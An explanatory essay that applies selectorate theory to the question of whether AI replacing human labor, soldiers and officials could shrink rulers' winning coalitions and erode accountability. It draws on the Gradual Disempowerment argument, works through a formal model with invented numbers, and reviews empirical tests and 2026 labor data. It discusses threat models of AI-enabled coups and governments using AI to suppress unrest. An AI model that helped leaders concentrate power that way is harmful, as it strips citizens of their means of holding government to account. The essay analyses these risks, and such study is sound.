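# How replacing human labor with AI could shrink winning coalitions and erode accountability

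## Whom rulers depend on and what AI could change

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory, a political science theory of how leaders stay in power and what that means for the people they govern. They start from the observation that every ruler needs the cooperation of some other people, who expect something in return. The fewer of these people a leader needs, the less everyone else can expect to receive.

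Much of what leaders need from other people is work. People earn the wages that the government taxes, serve in the army and run the offices. If AI did that work, leaders might need fewer people, and most of the population might be worse governed as a result. But it isn't obvious that needing fewer people would lead to worse government.

### The general and the president

The theory assumes that an elected president is no nobler than a general at the head of a junta (the small group of officers who run a country after a coup). It assumes both want to stay in office as long as they can, but they differ in whose support they need.

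The general needs the support of about a dozen commanders. If enough of them turned on him, he would lose power within days. They are his *winning coalition*, the people whose support a leader must have to stay in power. They come from a larger group called the *selectorate*, which is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of becoming one of the essential supporters. Under the junta, that might be the officer corps, since a colonel today could be one of the dozen next year. In a US presidential election, the selectorate is the registered voters, and the winning coalition is the tens of millions of voters who carry a candidate to 270 votes in the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the president.

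Suppose each leader has a billion dollars to spend on staying in office (the numbers are invented). The general can give each of the twelve commanders about $83 million. If the president split the money among 40 million supporters, each would get $25, which doesn't buy much loyalty. The president does better to spend it on clean water or roads, which all 40 million can use at once, along with everyone who voted for the other candidate or didn't vote.

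Roads, clean water, public health and civil liberties are *public goods*, benefits that reach everyone. The commanders' millions are *private goods*, rewards that only members of the winning coalition receive. Private goods can also be contracts, posts or bribes. Leaders provide a mix of both. Presidents give ambassadorships to donors, and juntas pay for national defense, which protects farmers as well as generals. The theory uses a formal model to relate the proportions of the mix to the size of the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors intended the theory to apply to any organization with a leader, including companies.

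### The claim about AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have served their people partly because they needed them. The paper also covers the economy and culture, but its chapter on states is the one relevant to leaders and coalitions.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep a government responsive to their interests both explicitly, by voting and taking part in public debate, and implicitly, because governments have relied on them for taxes, military service, and labor to run the economy and the administration. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that a government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights to the people who will fight in it. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested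 in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. They suspect that the implicit pressure may matter more than elections do. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse an order.

AI could weaken the pressure on governments to serve their citizens. If AI systems do much of the work, a large part of tax revenue will come from the profits they generate, and the government will have less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, skilled and productive. If AI systems do much of the policing and soldiering, the government will risk less by antagonizing the people who used to do those jobs. And if AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may find it harder to use those laws against the government.

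The process is called gradual because it would come from step-by-step improvements in AI, unlike the sudden takeover that people usually imagine. Nobody has to plan it, because a government that keeps people in jobs that machines do better may fall behind its rivals and will pay more for its administration. Replacing officials also has a less innocent attraction. Human officials build up their own power bases and sometimes object on grounds of conscience, which AI systems would not do so long as they remained under control.

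In the milder version, elections continue and life may even improve in some respects, with less crime and quicker public services. But citizens have little real influence, and the government loses less than it used to by rolling back their liberties. In the extreme version, the government stops serving citizens at all. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI wealth and sharing it out, an obvious remedy, would make people dependent on the government just as it stops depending on them.

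This argument rests on incentives and history, and the paper contains no statistical test of it. The paper acknowledges that the importance of implicit pressure is hard to judge, because nobody has seen a society without it. Its closest example is the "rentier state", a government that lives largely off oil or other outside income and can be less attentive to its own people. The example is suggestive, but the comparison is limited because an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks.

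### Revenue, removal and revolt

There is a further difficulty. "The government needs people" can mean several things, and selectorate theory is useful mainly because it forces them apart.

A general who rules through a junta needs the taxes a nurse pays. He doesn't need her support, since she is not one of the dozen commanders who keep him in power and never will be. But he does have to worry that she and a million others will one day fill the streets. AI could therefore change three separate things: where the government's revenue comes from, how many people can unseat the leader by withdrawing their support, and how likely a revolt is to succeed.

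If the treasury were funded by taxes on data centers instead of taxes on wages, the general would have less reason to keep the nurse healthy and working, and she might well be worse off. Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the "resource curse" of countries rich in oil. But the change in revenue doesn't change the winning coalition. The general still needs the same twelve commanders, and in a democracy with the same data centers, the president still needs the same 40 million votes.

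The winning coalition is made up of the people who can unseat the leader, and it would shrink if AI replaced some of them. Suppose one of the twelve commands the tank brigades, and AI systems learn to drive the tanks and take orders directly from the general. That commander's loyalty would no longer matter much, and the general would have eleven people to keep happy instead of twelve. If AI replaced enough of the others, one person with a few loyal technicians might hold a country, which is the worry behind the phrase "AI-enabled coups". This could happen even if the nurse's taxes remained as important as ever.

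People outside the selectorate have no regular way to remove a leader, but they can revolt and make the country ungovernable. A leader who fears this will treat them better than the number of essential supporters alone would suggest. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it created any real pressure. If they are right, people outside the selectorate would lose their last resort, even if the government's revenue and the commanders the leader depends on stayed the same.

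These changes may well happen together, and one may cause another, but they require different evidence. For example, a study of oil states is evidence about rulers' revenue and perhaps nothing else, while a study of how coups fail is evidence about removing rulers.

### Losing a job and losing a say

In selectorate theory, the size of the winning coalition depends on the rules and realities of holding power: who may vote, whether officials count the votes honestly, who commands the troops, and whose refusal to cooperate would bring the leader down. Claims that AI will shrink winning coalitions are often based on the inference that leaders will need fewer people if AI takes people's jobs. Employment is not one of the factors that set coalition size, so this inference does not hold without further argument.

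Pensioners and jobless students vote, and a president needs their votes as much as anyone's. Medieval serfs did most of the work in their kingdoms but had no say in who was king. A democracy could in principle automate every job, and if it kept holding honest elections, its president would need as many votes as before.

So somebody has to argue for the missing step, and there seem to be two main ways to do it.

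One way to assess how AI could shrink a winning coalition is to look at the jobs that give people power over the leader. When a tank commander, a police chief or the official who certifies election results becomes dispensable, that person's hold over the leader disappears along with the job. Few jobs are like this, and automating the work of accountants, truck drivers and graphic designers, however painful, does not have the same effect.

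The other way is indirect. Leaders would generally prefer a smaller coalition, since it leaves them fewer people to satisfy. If the main thing stopping them in a democracy is the prospect of strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who stay in their barracks, then automation removes that obstacle, and a later leader can rig elections or narrow the vote at little risk. Kulveit and colleagues have something like this in mind when they write that it could become easier to take power back from citizens. But if the main obstacles are courts, rival parties and voters' own attachment to elections, mass unemployment might leave the coalition about as large as it is now. Which explanation is closer to the truth may differ between an old democracy and a shaky one.

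### How far AI had replaced labor by December 2026

AI capabilities have changed very quickly. One measure is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects where the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later the best score was 41.3%, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of its new model. The other models in that comparison scored between about 18% and 21%, so the jump is recent even by the field's standards. The index covers only work that people can deliver over the internet, which excludes nursing, bricklaying, soldiering and policing. The last two matter more for who can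 unseat a leader.

Employment has moved far less. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, as Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. The number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, although economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. The low unemployment rate makes the job market look somewhat better than it is. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because people left the labor force, which shrank by a million over the year. AI may not be the reason for the weak job market. One bank economist quoted by Carbonaro attributes the weak demand for new jobs to an aging workforce and to immigration. A single month's job count is also unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) had reported a gain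 of 165,000 for October, and the bureau has since cut its September and October figures by a combined 78,000.

Employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 692,510 job cuts announced by US employers from January to November 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of these, or 21%, up 160% from the same months of 2025, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). These figures cover planned cuts and rely on the reasons employers chose to give. Even at face value, the cuts attributed to AI amount to fewer than one in a thousand people in the US labor force. Total announced cuts were 41% lower than in 2025, but more than half of that drop came from government, where cuts had been unusually heavy the year before.

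The clearest sign of replacement is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in other occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap. The gap among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to do tasks for them than to help them do the tasks themselves. The paper presents these findings as descriptive, not causal. This caution is warranted because the gap narrows after accounting for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI.

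Research from Europe has produced similar findings. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, while firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people in total as other firms. The German ifo Institute, in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), also reports that career starters are faring worse while overall employment is stable.

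Some studies don't find that young people are losing out in absolute terms. Using job postings and employment records from 41 countries, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) found that the junior share of staff falls after a company adopts AI, but mainly because the company takes on more senior people. Total employment may even grow a little. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant jump in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is compatible with the 19% gap, since a graduate who can't get work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. That graduate still pays taxes, though probably less, and can still vote.

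## How the size of the winning coalition sets spending

Selectorate theory gives a precise account of how much voters gain from their votes, or generals from their loyalty. A leader and a rival bid for the same supporters, and the bidding determines how much the leader must spend, what she spends it on and how much she can keep for herself.

### The two offers

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, model the contest as a game that repeats forever. In every round the leader has a fixed amount of revenue. She picks a coalition of W members of the selectorate and announces how much she will spend on public goods and on private goods, which she divides equally among the coalition. She keeps whatever revenue is left.

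A challenger then makes a rival offer. He also needs W supporters, and at least one must come from the leader's coalition, or she still has everyone she needs. So he approaches the member least attached to her, recruits the rest from outside her coalition, and promises to spend the entire revenue on his supporters. He can afford to keep none of it for one round if that gets him into office.

If supporters cared only about the current round, the leader would have to spend everything too. But they also care about what happens afterwards, which puts the challenger at a disadvantage. The model assumes that leaders and supporters have personal ties, anything from friendship to a shared ideology, and that leaders prefer to rely on the people closest to them. Everyone knows who is close to the present leader, but nobody knows who is close to the challenger until he takes office. He will then drop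 many of the people who helped him and replace them with people he is closer to. A defector has the same chance as anyone else in the selectorate, W/S, of being in the new coalition.

Suppose the general with twelve commanders has an officer corps of 1,200. A commander who joins a coup gets a large reward at once, then has a one in a hundred chance of a lasting place among the new twelve. The coup's leader may promise to keep him, but nothing forces the leader to honor that promise.

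The commander runs no such risk with public goods, since he will drive on the same roads whether or not the new ruler likes him. But he could lose future private goods, which the present leader can guarantee him and the challenger can offer only a chance of receiving. The leader can therefore offer him less today than the challenger does and still keep his support. She can keep the difference for herself or spend it on any project she likes.

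This reluctance to defect is called the *loyalty norm*. It comes from fear of exclusion, not honor or affection, and it grows stronger as the coalition gets smaller relative to the selectorate.

### Why private goods cost more in a large coalition

Suppose a unit of public goods costs p dollars, however many people use it, and a unit of private goods costs one dollar per recipient. Giving one unit of private goods to each of the W members of the coalition then costs W dollars, so the size of the coalition acts as the price of private goods. A leader who provides g units of public goods and z units of private goods per member spends pg + Wz dollars.

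This is why the general pays his commanders while the president builds roads. In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader can spend $1,000 either on a public good worth $20 to everyone or on cash split evenly among her coalition. Once she has more than fifty supporters, each one's share of the cash is less than $20, so the public good is the better offer.

### A worked example

In practice, leaders provide both kinds of goods, and the mix depends on how much people value each. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) uses numerical examples in which a coalition member's benefit in one round is √g + √z and an outsider's is √g. Each extra unit of a good adds less benefit than the one before, so it is never best to spend everything on one kind. The paper's full model also includes revolts, oil and aid revenue, and taxes that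 rise when public goods make people more productive. The example here uses the same benefit functions but omits those features and holds revenue fixed at R.

The challenger spends all of R in the way his supporters like best. The most he can give each of them in the first round is

B = √(R(1/p + 1/W)).

The leader offers the same package, g and z, in every round. A supporter who stays gets √g + √z now and in each later round. A supporter who defects gets B now and, in each later round, √g plus a W/S chance of √z, because the new leader will offer the same package once he is secure.

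How much the later rounds matter depends on patience. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next round. Then a benefit of 1 in every later round is worth d/(1−d) today. If the two options are equally good, the future public goods cancel, since the supporter gets them either way, and what remains is

√g + a√z = B, where a = 1 + (d/(1−d))(1 − W/S).

The number *a* measures the loyalty norm. If *a* is 2, the private benefits the leader provides count double when her supporters decide whether to stay, because by leaving they would lose future benefits as well as today's share.

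The leader looks for the cheapest package that satisfies this condition. An extra dollar must do equally well at holding supporters whichever kind of good it buys, which requires √z/√g = ap/W. Putting that back into the condition gives two shares:

- The leader spends (W + p)/(W + a²p) of her revenue.
- Of what she spends, W/(W + a²p) goes to public goods.

Total revenue has dropped out, so rich and poor governments divide their money in the same proportions. Suppose that S is 1,000,000, p is 1,000 and d is 0.5 (these numbers are invented). The last column of the table assumes revenue of $1 billion.

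| Coalition size (W) | Public goods | Private goods | Leader keeps | Private goods per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | $9 |
| 10,000 | 56% | 22% | 21% | $22,000 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 32% | 60% | $320,000 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 26% | 73% | $2.6 million |

With half a million essential supporters, almost all the revenue goes to public goods. With a hundred, less than one percent goes to public goods, and the leader keeps nearly three quarters. The hundred supporters together receive a smaller share than a thousand would, but each gets about eight times as much.

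The decline is very uneven. If the coalition shrinks from 500,000 to 100,000, public goods still take 94% of revenue. Their share collapses between 10,000 and 1,000, as W approaches the price of public goods. The coalition size at which this would happen in a real country depends on values nobody has measured. If AI reduced the number of essential supporters by four fifths, the effect could therefore be small or large, depending on how many there were to begin with.

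The exact percentages also depend on the assumption of one permanent package. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's original version, the leader instead chooses this round's goods while taking future private goods as already settled. Public goods would then take 99.6%, 77%, 22% and 2.5% of revenue. As in the table, they nearly vanish when the coalition is tiny, but the fall is gentler. Zeilberger (2024) derives the condition behind the table from the same model in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*.

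The size of the selectorate affects spending even if the coalition stays the same size. If W stays at 10,000 while S falls from 1,000,000 to 20,000, a defector's chance of a place in the next coalition rises from one in a hundred to one in two, so he is harder to keep loyal. The leader has to raise her total spending from 79% to 90% of revenue, and the share for public goods rises from 56% to 73%.

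The leader benefits when her supporters are patient. With W at 10,000 and S back at 1,000,000, raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts her spending from 79% of revenue to about 10%, because supporters who care more about the future are more afraid of losing their places. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues contrast this with the usual result in game theory, where patience helps people cooperate.

### Who wants which rules

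A leader who could choose the rules would want a small W and a large S. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the best system for her is an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. Almost anyone could in principle join the coalition, so every member is replaceable, and she has to pay very few people. The money she keeps helps her survive, since she can use it to compensate her supporters in a bad year. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that democratic leaders stay in office about half as long as autocrats on average.

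People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they gain when W rises and when S falls. In the model, this is true whether or not they belong to the selectorate.

Coalition members are harder to place. Here are the benefits per round in the worked example, again with revenue of $1 billion (the units are those of the square roots and mean nothing in themselves):

| Coalition size (W) | Outsider | Coalition member |
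|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 997 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 751 | 901 |
| 2,000 | 409 | 817 |
| 1,000 | 283 | 849 |
| 100 | 81 | 1,699 |

A larger coalition spreads the private goods among more people, which lowers each member's benefit, but it also weakens the loyalty norm and forces the leader to spend more, which raises it. The first effect is stronger until W reaches about 2,000, so the member's benefit falls. After that the second effect is stronger, and the benefit slowly rises. A member would be best off in a very small coalition, but one who is stuck in a coalition of several thousand does better if it grows.

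Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see this pattern in the history of monarchies. While the court is small, both the king and his courtiers want to keep it small. If it grows past the turning point, only the king still wants a small court. The courtiers start to favor letting in even more people, because that makes the king work harder for them.

Members of a coalition of a thousand have reason to oppose a cut to a hundred because nobody knows who will stay, even though the table shows that the benefit to those who do would double. A member with a one in ten chance of staying can expect 0.1 × 1,699 + 0.9 × 81, or about 243, against the 849 he has now. He would do better to back a challenger before the purge begins. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that a leader who wants to shrink the coalition usually has to do it by surprise.

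Their example is Saddam Hussein. On July 22, 1979, six days after he took over Iraq's presidency, he called the government's leading figures to a meeting and announced that he had discovered a plot, which most people think he made up. He then named 68 of the men there as conspirators, one at a time. Guards escorted out those who were reluctant to leave, and the regime later executed 22 of the 68. The men who remained cheered loudly once they realized they were safe.

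The same reasoning applies when a leader purges commanders by replacing them with AI. Commanders who see that AI will soon make them dispensable have a reason to act while the leader still needs them. Gradual replacement might avoid this if each step threatens only a few people and the others believe they will keep their places.

These preferences hold only if the winning coalition is no more than about half of the selectorate. Above that, the results for W and S reverse. Suppose a challenger needed 900,000 supporters out of a million. The leader could block him by keeping just 100,001 people, and raising the requirement further would leave her with even fewer to please. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspect that this is why such systems are rare. They write that democracies commonly have winning coalitions of around half the selectorate, which is at the threshold. The share is lower in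 parliamentary systems. A prime minister needs at most half of the legislators, and each legislator needs at most half of the local vote, so no more than a quarter of the voters are essential.

### Doubts about the model

The leader's advantage depends on the assumption that places in the present coalition are safe, which has not been true under many dictators. Zeilberger cites Stalin's and Mao's purges and the Derg, Ethiopia's ruling council in the 1970s, whose factions jailed and killed one another until nearly all of its chief founders were gone. She finds that if supporters are exactly as unsure of their future under the leader as under the challenger, the leader has no advantage, has to match the challenger's offer in full and keeps nothing.

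In the worked example this means setting a to 1. Public goods then take 99.8% of revenue with a coalition of 500,000, 91% with 10,000, 50% with 1,000 and 9% with 100. The loyalty norm therefore explains what the leader keeps, but only part of the neglect of public goods. Even without it, a leader with few supporters spends mostly on private goods, because they are cheap to provide to so few people.

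Zeilberger treats equal uncertainty as an extreme, with most real autocracies somewhere between it and the original model. Hu Jintao's China, where the party leadership stayed largely intact for a decade, is close to the original. She also draws the strange implication that supporters may tolerate purges, or even stir up trouble in their own ranks, because a leader must spend more to hold an insecure coalition and those who survive get more. Her model also predicts more public goods under leaders with insecure coalitions, which she concedes fits badly with Stalin or Idi Amin. She suggests that they may have weakened potential challengers so much that the competition hardly worked.

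Zeilberger's result might matter for AI, because a leader who could replace any supporter with a machine at short notice would find it hard to promise anyone a lasting place. By her logic, the leader would then have to pay more to the supporters who were still needed. The effect is strongest when the coalition is small. With 100 supporters in the worked example, equal uncertainty raises the leader's spending from about 27% of revenue to all of it.

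Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the link between large coalitions and public goods depends on a few peculiar modeling choices that the theory's core assumptions don't justify. In simpler models that keep those assumptions, leaders with large coalitions don't necessarily rely on public goods, though they may be more likely to provide *club goods*, which everyone in a group can share but outsiders can't get, such as a park that only residents of one district may use.

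The worked example can show why club goods might make such a difference, although it is separate from Arena and Nicoletti's own models. The leader now has a third option, a club good that reaches the whole coalition and nobody else. It costs the same as a public good and adds its own square root to members' benefits. Like a road, it costs no more when more members share it, and because supporters lose it if a new leader excludes them, it also gives them a reason to stay loyal. With a coalition of 500,000, the leader puts about 43% of revenue into the club good, public goods drop from 99% to 19%, and she keeps the other 38%.

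That is an extreme case, because real politicians can't restrict a benefit to exactly the people who voted for them, especially under a secret ballot. They can partly do so by favoring regions, industries or age groups. The more precisely they can target, the less outsiders can count on benefiting from a large coalition. Arena and Nicoletti's revised version of the theory still centers on the size of the winning coalition. But if they are right, a larger coalition mainly means that more people share in the benefits, and those left out may gain little.

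A more basic difficulty is deciding who belongs to the coalition. The review article *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" are useful concepts in autocracies where formal rules for changing leaders don't exist or don't matter. Election rules set the number of votes needed to win, but a general may not know how many commanders he needs until some of them turn against him.

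## Tests of selectorate theory

Testing the theory requires a value of W for every country in every year. Researchers can't count essential supporters directly, so they have looked for outward signs of a coalition's size. Much of the argument over the results is about whether those signs measure coalition size or just democracy.

### The first measure of W

In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors used a checklist. A country gets one point for each of these conditions that it meets in a given year:

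- The government is not a military regime.
- The chief executive did not inherit the office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
- The office is reasonably open to newcomers.
- Parties compete for power.

W is the number of points divided by four, so it takes one of five values from 0 to 1. Most of the items come from Polity, a database that rates how democratic countries are.

The checklist measures W without counting the coalition's members, so a score of 0.5 means that a country meets two of the conditions, not that the leader needs half of the selectorate. The measure of S is even cruder. It has only three possible values, which depend on how the country chooses its legislature. By definition, a winning coalition can't be larger than the selectorate it comes from. But Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, found that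 W exceeds S in 1,513 of the book's 12,459 yearly observations. They suggest measuring W by the population share of the ethnic groups represented in the government. This avoids the impossible cases but works only where politics is organized along ethnic lines.

Even with this rough measure, the book found that countries with large coalitions spend more on education and health care, vaccinate more children and give more people clean water, as Gallagher and Hanson (2013) recount in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*. These countries also have less illiteracy and grow faster. Life expectancy was about 13.5 years higher in countries with the largest coalitions than in those with the smallest.

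### An error in the controls

Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, and many are rich. If their citizens live longer, democracy or wealth may explain it better than coalition size does. Researchers usually address this with a regression that includes coalition size (W), democracy and income, and estimates the effect of each while holding the others fixed. When W and democracy rise together, the regression can't separate their effects, so it relies on cases where one rises without the other.

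Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors instead used residualization. They predicted each country's democracy score from W and S, then controlled only for the residual, the part of the score that W and S did not predict. They treated income the same way. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this defeats the purpose of a control. Because the residual is uncorrelated with W, the regression attributes everything that W and democracy have in common to W.

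Adding the democracy residuals gives the same coefficient for W as leaving democracy out altogether. Clarke and Stone demonstrated this on government expenditure, where the coefficient was 7.76 with W as the only explanatory variable and still exactly 7.76 after they added the residuals.

Government spending is an important test of the theory, which predicts that leaders with large coalitions must spend more to keep their supporters. In the book's fuller regression, the coefficient on coalition size (W) was 2.32, so spending was about 2.3 percentage points of GDP higher under the largest coalitions than under the smallest. When Clarke and Stone used the actual figures for democracy and income, the coefficient became −4.47, so larger coalitions were associated with lower spending. Both estimates were statistically significant.

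The size of the error can be worked out by hand. In the book's test on national savings, the coefficient on W was 12.64. An increase of one in W went with an increase of 1.01 in the democracy measure and 3.69 in the logarithm of income. The effects of those two variables on savings were −7.74 and 6.24. Residualization therefore added

1.01 × (−7.74) + 3.69 × 6.24 ≈ 15.22

to the coefficient on W. Without the error, it is 12.64 − 15.22 = −2.58, which is not significantly different from zero. Income did most of the damage here. Rich countries save more and also tend to have high W scores, and the method gave W the credit for their wealth.

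Clarke and Stone reran the tests in the book's two main empirical chapters. Of 70 coefficients on W or W/S, 33 failed, of which 28 lost their significance and 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The estimate of 13.5 extra years of life was more than four times too high, and the corrected figure is less than three and a half years. The original method had understated a few effects, including those on trade and measles vaccination. But the failures included the results that the book's authors had considered most important, such as those on government spending and economic growth.

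Clarke and Stone also tried another measure of W/S, drawn from the work of the political scientist G. Bingham Powell. It produced 10 significant results against the theory, 2 in its favor and 17 insignificant ones. They acknowledge that the theory may be right and that the problem may lie in the data. W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99 in the book's data, so the tests could hardly separate the effect of a small coalition from that of a strong loyalty norm, which the model treats as distinct.

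In correspondence with Clarke and Stone, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors defended residualization by arguing that democracy is partly a product of W. Clarke and Stone replied that the method doesn't solve this problem, because it amounts to leaving democracy out of the regression if democracy belongs there, and is unnecessary if it doesn't.

That seems right as a matter of statistics, but the objection has some merit. If exercise improves health mainly by strengthening the heart, a study that compared only people with equally strong hearts would find almost no benefit from exercise. Similarly, if large coalitions improve government by sustaining democracy, holding democracy fixed hides part of their effect. But the book had claimed that W matters even after accounting for democracy, and its tests couldn't support that claim.

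### The second round

*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008), written by the same four people as the book, concedes the critics' point about method but not their conclusion. It reports new tests without residualization that control for the elements of democracy other than W. In these tests, W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

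The two sides reached different results at least partly because they asked different questions. Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy as a whole, which overlaps heavily with W. Morrow and colleagues compared W with what remains of democracy once W is removed. Their results show that the items on the checklist predict public goods better than the rest of democracy does, but not that the items work by enlarging the coalition. Open recruitment and competing parties might improve government because they make it easier to replace an incompetent leader, and that improvement would also appear as an effect of W.

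Gallagher and Hanson remained skeptical because the measurement problems persisted. They cited separate work in which Hanson found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W affects public goods in ways that ordinary measures of political rights and competition don't capture.

A later, better index uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that surveys experts about the politics of nearly every country since 1789. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, describe its four components: how independent the body that runs elections is, how independent opposition parties are, how hard it is to form or join a party, and whether power passes within a family, an army or a single ruling party. They put the four on a common scale, average them and rescale the average to run from 0 to 1. The index takes thousands of values, compared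 with five for the earlier one, so it captures much smaller differences between countries.

In *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared this index with eight widely used indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. The new index generally fit the data better across all countries, among democracies alone, and among non-democracies alone. The results within each group support the theory because they can't merely reflect the gap between democracies and dictatorships. But non-democracies also differ in how much competition they allow, which is what the index measures, so the number of army officers whose support a leader needs could double without changing the country's score.

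### Dictatorships that don't fit

Gallagher and Hanson point out that China and Vietnam don't look like North Korea, although all Communist countries should if a small coalition leads to neglect. Both China and Vietnam have grown fast and sharply reduced poverty while a narrow elite kept political power. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore also grew rapidly under narrow elites, so the pattern can't easily be attributed to Communism. Dictatorships have produced both the best and the worst economic performances in the world.

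Gallagher and Hanson trace the problem to two assumptions. The first is that a leader chooses a single amount of public goods, which include both schools and free speech. In the model, a leader who wants more schools therefore has to allow more free speech, which rules out a government that educates its people and jails its critics. The idea of a winning coalition doesn't require this assumption, and a more flexible model could separate the two goods.

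The other assumption is that all members of the selectorate want the same things, so only their number matters. In the model, a dozen generals who live off smuggling would get the same policies as a dozen industrialists who need ports and trained workers. In practice the industrialists might well push for schools and roads out of self-interest, and everyone else would benefit. If AI left a leader dependent on fewer people, it could matter a good deal whether those people were police chiefs or the owners of data centers, but W would be the same in either case.

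*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that the flaws in measuring W and S also undermine the book's claims about how long rulers survive, and concludes that the theory is an imprecise tool for understanding authoritarian rule.

Weeks argues in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that some authoritarian leaders face punishment from the people around them for foreign policy failures, while others can survive almost any failure. Some kinds of dictatorship are also less likely to go to war than others, and some are more likely to win the wars they start. So a leader who depends on few supporters may or may not be accountable to them. A dozen commanders constrain a leader more if they can meet and agree to remove him than if they inform on one another.

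### Asking who supports the regime

Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Throne*, took a more direct approach and surveyed about 1,000 country experts. Their Regime Support and Opposition Groups data cover roughly 2,000 regimes in almost 200 countries from 1789 to 2020. A group counts as a supporter if it backs the regime and losing its backing would substantially raise the regime's chance of falling. The experts choose supporters from fourteen kinds of group, such as military officers, business elites and urban workers. They also judge the size of the whole coalition, from about 1 percent of the population or less to more than 30 percent.

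A statistical model combines the answers into a score, which runs from −3.9 to 2.9 for coalition size. The units have no natural meaning, but scores can be compared. Democracies average 1.4 and autocracies −0.6.

The score concerns support for the regime rather than the leader, so it isn't quite a measure of W. In a democracy, the experts name the groups that sustain the democratic system, whether or not those groups voted for the current president. In a junta the distinction nearly disappears, since supporting the regime means supporting the officers in charge. The score therefore matches W most closely in autocracies, where the older indexes are weakest.

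Autocracies vary widely in coalition size. About 6 percent of the yearly observations of autocracies score above the median for democracies. Regimes led by a dominant party have the broadest coalitions on average, at 0.9, while military regimes and monarchies average −0.3. But scores also vary widely within regime types. Egypt's military regime under Nasser scored about 1.3, while some of Bolivia's in the early nineteenth century scored well below −2. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that formal institutions are a poor proxy for coalition size. This is a problem for both versions of W, which consist almost entirely of measures of institutions.

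China scored about 1.7 in the 2000s, slightly above the median democracy, which might partly explain why its government built so many roads and schools. A defender of selectorate theory could argue that China was never a small-coalition country and only looked like one because researchers judged it by its institutions. But this argument creates some difficulty for the theory, because if one-party rule is compatible with a broad coalition, then a broad coalition doesn't guarantee civil liberties.

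Judgments like these are uncertain. Three of the four experts on Mobutu's Zaire counted the military among the regime's supporters in 1980, and the experts on Saudi Arabia in 1997 split evenly. Knutsen and colleagues also compared this measure of coalition size with one from a separate dataset. Across the 30 to 40 countries in both datasets, the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.56 in the four years they compared. They expected no more than a moderate match, because the other dataset counts everyone who sides with the leader, including people whose support makes little difference. In Rwanda in 1980, for instance, 62 percent of the population belonged to the leader's bloc, but the coalition that kept the regime in power was smaller than in most countries.

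Coalitions have also grown. The average autocracy's score rose from −1.1 in 1900 to 0.4 in 1980, and the share of countries that were democratic rose from about 11 percent in 1900 to 46 percent in 1990. The world average score has barely moved since 1990. Russia shows that a coalition can broaden without democracy. In 1900 the tsar relied on the aristocracy, large landowners, officials and the army, and the regime scored 0.2. By the 1960s the Soviet regime scored 1.8, with urban and rural workers among its supporters.

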